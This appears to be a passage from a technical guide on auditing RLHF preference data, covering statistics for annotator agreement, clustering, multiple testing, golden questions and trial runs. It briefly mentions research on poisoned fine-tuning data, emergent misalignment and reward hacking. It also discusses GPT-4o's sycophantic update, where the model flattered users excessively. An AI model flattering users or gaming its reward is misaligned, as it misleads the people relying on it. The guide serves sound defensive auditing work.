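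Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result as the forecast, but an auditor who doesn't yet know the outcome can't tell which multiple is best. In the reported comparisons, the method took less than a third of the computing time of training, and four examples were enough to forecast that mentions of Reagan would rise. The method may therefore be useful as an early warning, but not as an estimate of how much a model will change. It would also need a separate test on preference pairs, where the difference between two responses matters more than what they have in common.

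*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) shows that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) found that harmful data can have a larger effect when mixed with clean data, so an auditor can't always test each part of a dataset separately and add up the results.

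### The rest of the training recipe

The covariance formula includes the starting model's responses, the optimization strength and any other rewards that developers add to the score, none of which are in a preference file. In the example file, the same 60% win rate produced between 39% and 96% agreement, depending on the optimization strength. If developers add a second reward that subtracts 0.41 points from agreeing responses, the same labels produce no change.

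*SimHack* (October 2026) finds that the onset of reward hacking depends on the whole training recipe, which makes it hard to derive a safe stopping point from the data alone. Auditors can correctly predict that a behavior will become more common without knowing when the policy will begin to sacrifice quality for it.

The balance between rewards mattered in OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days, after users noticed that the model had become far too flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An audit of the ratings might have found that users favor responses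 that agree with them. To predict the model's sycophancy, the auditor would also have needed to know how strongly the main reward opposed that preference and how much weight OpenAI planned to give each reward.

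## How many labels an audit needs, and in what order to run the checks

An auditor usually has no say over the other rewards in a training recipe, but can decide how many labels to check and which ones. The example file's agreement rate comes from 1,000 shared pairs. For a rate a measured on n independent pairs, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a) / n)

For a rate of 73% measured on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which gives the 95% interval of 70–76% used earlier. Halving that error takes 4,000 pairs. With only 200 pairs, the standard error is 3.1 points, which is small enough to distinguish 73% from 60% but not from 78%.

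### When a few annotators give most of the labels

The formula assumes that every pair is a fresh piece of evidence. Labels from one annotator aren't, because someone who is careless or has unusual taste will disagree with others again and again. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which multiplies the squared standard error:

design effect = 1 + (w − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike two results are when they come from the same annotator. If every annotator labels the same number of pairs, w is that number. Otherwise, w is the sum of the annotators' squared label counts divided by the total number of labels.

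The counts are often very unequal. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose the example file's 1,000 second labels have a similar split, with 40 from each of 20 people and one each from 200 others. Then w is 32:

| ρ | Standard error of the agreement rate | Equivalent number of independent pairs |
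|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 points | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 points | 390 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 points | 140 |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has directly measured ρ among RLHF annotators. An auditor who knows which annotator gave each label can avoid guessing it by drawing annotators at random with replacement, keeping all of each annotator's labels, and recalculating the agreement rate. After many repetitions, the standard deviation of those rates estimates the standard error.

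Buying more labels from the same people soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.05, the labels from 20 annotators are equivalent to at most 20/0.05, or 400, independent pairs, however many they label. This limit applies if the auditor wants to know how annotators in general would judge the file; the simple formula is fine for describing only these 20 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that analyses that tracked raters' behavior across items needed more raters, for example 100 instead of 40 on the DICES dataset.

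Prompts can cluster too. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, has 48 items for each medical question. A within-question correlation of 0.05 would give a design effect of 3.35, so 480 such items would provide about as much information as 143 independent ones.

Repeated labels from one language model are the worst case. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that treating ten ratings from the same model as independent typically made the standard error 2.7 times too small. For the most correlated model, ten ratings were equivalent to 1.116 independent ones, and twenty were equivalent to 1.123.

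### Finding rare patterns

Some of the worst patterns in Dolci occurred in about 0.1% of pairs. The chance that n random pairs include at least one example of such a pattern is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 pairs. Reading that many takes 50 hours at a minute each, and the auditor may see only one odd pair and dismiss it. For a 95% chance of seeing at least five examples, the auditor would have to read over 9,000 pairs.

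Sampling within clusters is much more efficient than sampling at random. The auditor groups the pairs by topic, using text embeddings or a model's internal features but not the labels, and reads a few from every group. Suppose the example file splits into 500 groups, one of which consists of exactly the 50 pairs that show the pattern. If the auditor reads five pairs per group, or 2,500 in total, five of the 50 are certain to be among them. A random sample of 2,500 pairs would include five or more only 11% of the time.

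This works only if the grouping isolates the pattern. If those 50 pairs sit in a group of 500, an auditor who reads five pairs from that group has a 41% chance of seeing one of them. The sample also overrepresents small groups, so the auditor has to weight each group's result by its share of the file to estimate an overall rate. If all 50 labels in the rare group are wrong, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the file's noise rate, so a model can learn strange behavior from a file whose overall noise rate is low.

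### Testing hundreds of features

If an auditor tests 400 features, some will seem to predict the labels just by chance. A feature's p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the feature had no effect. With the usual cutoff of 0.05, about 20 of 400 features with no effect would pass.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, here giving 0.000125. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but makes it much harder for small clusters to pass. The table shows how far above 50% a feature's win rate must be to pass.

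| Pairs in which the responses differ on the feature | If the auditor tests one feature | If the auditor tests 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 51.4% | 52.7% |
| 500 | 54.4% | 58.6% |
| 50 | 63.9% | 77.1% |

A 60% win rate for agreeing with the user would pass with 500 relevant pairs. With 50, it would fail even without the correction.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends it for screening, where some false positives are tolerable, and stricter methods for confirming a claim. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. That feature and all those above it count as findings. Here are the six smallest p-values from a test of ten features:

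| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 |

If the other four p-values are above 0.1, the method keeps the first five, including the third, even though it is above its own limit. Bonferroni would keep two, and testing without a correction would keep six. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that the method's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence. Features such as length, lists and headings are correlated, so the guarantee may not cover them. The version that allows any kind of dependence keeps fewer results.

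In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for behavior patterns in other generative models. Without correction, 40–95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the search method. They then used half of the query budget for the search and half to test the results with new queries. Their correction uses e-values, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, and it works however the tests depend on one another. In the basic version, reporting 20 findings out of 400 with a false discovery rate of 10% requires each of the 20 to have an e-value of at least 200.

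The correction brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. Madras and colleagues recover some of this loss with a method that corrects for the number of hypotheses tested rather than a maximum fixed in advance. They studied trained models rather than datasets, but an auditor who uses a language model to propose patterns in preference pairs faces the same problem. The auditor can use the same remedy, searching one half of the file for patterns and testing them on the other half.

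The split-half check from Bhalla and colleagues keeps only effects that have the same sign in both halves of the data. It is simple but weaker than it sounds, because a feature with no effect passes half the time. It also rarely rejects anything that looks strong in the full dataset. With random halves of equal size, the chance of passing is about 1 minus the feature's p-value, so a fluke with a p-value of 0.01 still passes about 99% of the time. The check mostly removes large but noisy differences in small clusters. Splitting by annotator instead of at random makes it more useful, because a pattern that comes from a few people may then appear in only one half.

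### Questions with known answers

Many annotation projects catch careless annotators by mixing in questions whose answers they already know, often called golden questions. Preference data has few right answers, but some pairs are so lopsided that nearly every careful person would choose the same response. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, find them with a reward model. They calculate

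certainty = 2 × |½ − predicted chance that the first response wins|

and take the pairs with the highest values. In most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded label on more than 90% of its most certain tenth of pairs. That still leaves some doubtful answers, so they suggest that experts screen the candidates. They also want golden questions to look like ordinary ones, or annotators could save their effort for the test.

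To test this, they recruited 90 people to choose the safer response in each of nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. For half of the annotators, the golden questions looked ordinary. For the other half, the same two questions included an instruction such as "Please select Response 1". The table shows accuracy on the other seven pairs.

| Type of golden question | Passed both | Missed at least one |
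|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Annotators who missed a golden question did worse elsewhere. The paper also concludes that ordinary-looking questions separate annotators better, but with 45 people per version, a four-point difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

Two golden questions are too few to judge one annotator. Suppose careful annotators get 97% of them right, and careless annotators guess on 30% of all pairs and so get 83% right. With two questions, a rule that flags anyone with a miss flags 31% of careless annotators and 6% of careful ones. With twenty questions, a rule that flags anyone with three or more misses flags 69% of careless annotators and 2% of careful ones.

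Paying a bonus for passing makes detection harder because annotators can adjust their effort. If the pass mark is 80 out of 100, someone who could answer 95% correctly can ease off to 87% and still pass about 98% of the time. The company can raise the mark, but then some diligent annotators will miss their bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that in the hardest cases this risk shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 10 to 100 questions divides the risk by about 4.5, whereas it would fall exponentially if annotators' effort were fixed.

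Correct answers to golden questions are weak evidence of how well an annotator judges contested pairs. The seven other pairs in the experiment also had fairly clear answers, so the results don't show that people who pass are better at judging contested ones. Careful annotators also disagree on contested pairs, and an answer key can't be used to distinguish a considered minority view from a guess. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" could pass every golden question and still label hundreds of contested pairs in ways the designers didn't intend. The check can also be circular, because if the reward model is most certain when one response is much longer, annotators who always pick the longer response will pass.

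Repeated pairs cover contested cases better. In Liu and colleagues' other paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, an annotator who judges a share η of pairs carefully repeats their own label at the rate

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the share of carefully judged pairs on which the second answer is no better than a coin flip. A 90% repeat rate means η is 80% if δ is zero, and 89% if δ is 0.1. With 100 repeated pairs, the standard error of η is at least 6 points. That is a lot of repeats for one person, but it costs less than having an expert inspect several hundred of their labels.

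### The checks in order

The table shows an audit of the example file. It assumes four minutes per careful judgment, which is within the range that Chatbot Arena's experts took.

| Check | Cost | Decision it can change | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates and position | Minutes of computing | Drop copies, or randomize the order of responses in future | Whether the remaining labels are right |
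| Second labels | 1,000 labels, or 67 hours | Rewrite the instructions and relabel | Habits that annotators share |
| Cycles | 900 comparisons, or 60 hours | Relabel the cyclic triples | Conflicts between responses that nobody compared |
| Named features | Some computing and 400 judgments, or 27 hours | Relabel some pairs, or collect responses that separate two features | Features that nobody listed |
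| Unnamed features | About 48,000 short model queries, and reading | Relabel or drop a cluster | Differences that embeddings miss, such as one wrong digit |
| Trial run | At least two small training runs | Keep or abandon a repair | Effects of a larger model or stronger optimization |

**Duplicates and position.** The auditor should check for duplicates first because they distort the later checks. If copies of a pair fall in both halves of a split, a chance pattern can appear to replicate. Before deleting copies, the auditor should compare their labels, since they may provide second opinions or repeat judgments without any new labeling. If the file records the original order of the responses and that order was random, the first response should win half the time. With 50,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points, so even a 51% win rate would show a preference for one position,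 though such a small preference hardly matters.

Removing poor pairs can improve training. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, combined five public datasets and filtered out noisy and redundant pairs. The resulting dataset was 30% smaller than the best single one, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks, although choosing from five sources must also have helped.

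**Second labels** come before the feature analysis because new instructions would require new labels, which would make the feature results out of date. The auditor should spread the labels over many annotators and read the 270 disagreements for signs that people understood the task differently. Testing whether new instructions help takes many labels. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 73% to 78% requires about 1,150 pairs under each version of the instructions.

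The file has 40 cycles, about as many as evenly spread errors would produce, so the count gives no reason to act. A count above 52 would have stood out from that baseline. If a file has no fully compared triples, the 60 hours would probably be better spent on second labels.

**Named features.** The regression shows that agreeing with the user wins 60% of the time, but the auditor still has to find out whether the users were right. Reviewers could check 200 pairs in which the user was right and 200 in which the user was wrong. Each win rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish a harmless pattern (agreement wins 70% of the time when the user is right and 50% when the user is wrong) from a worrying one (50% and 70%). If the pattern is worrying and the designers want candid answers, they could relabel the pairs in which the user was wrong. They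 could also collect new pairs in which the candid response is as warm as the agreeable one.

**Unnamed features.** The cost in the table assumes the method of Movva and colleagues, with 32 features, five candidate descriptions for each feature and 300 test pairs per description. They reran their analysis of Anthropic's data twice, once with a different embedding model and once with a different random seed, and found closely matching features both times. An auditor can cheaply do the same before spending days reading examples. It is reasonable to drop a cluster because of what the analysis finds, but the Dolci fan fiction case showed that this may not remove the behavior.

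For the **trial run**, the auditor trains one small model on the original file and another on the repaired one, with everything else the same. A small reward model may be enough. On the largest dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, a reward model with 3 billion parameters predicted 68.6% of held-out labels, and one with 8 billion predicted 68.7%. For the policy, a model from the family that the developers will train is safer. When Djuhera and colleagues trained two models on the same set of coding preferences, Llama-3.1-8B's average on a group of general benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 60.1, while Qwen-2.5-7B's stayed at about 64.7.

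The auditor needs about 350 test prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some behavior from 30% to 40% of responses. Training each version more than once would show how much the result varies between runs. Some of the prompts should come from the suspicious clusters, because 350 general prompts have a 70% chance of including none on a topic that makes up 0.1% of the file.
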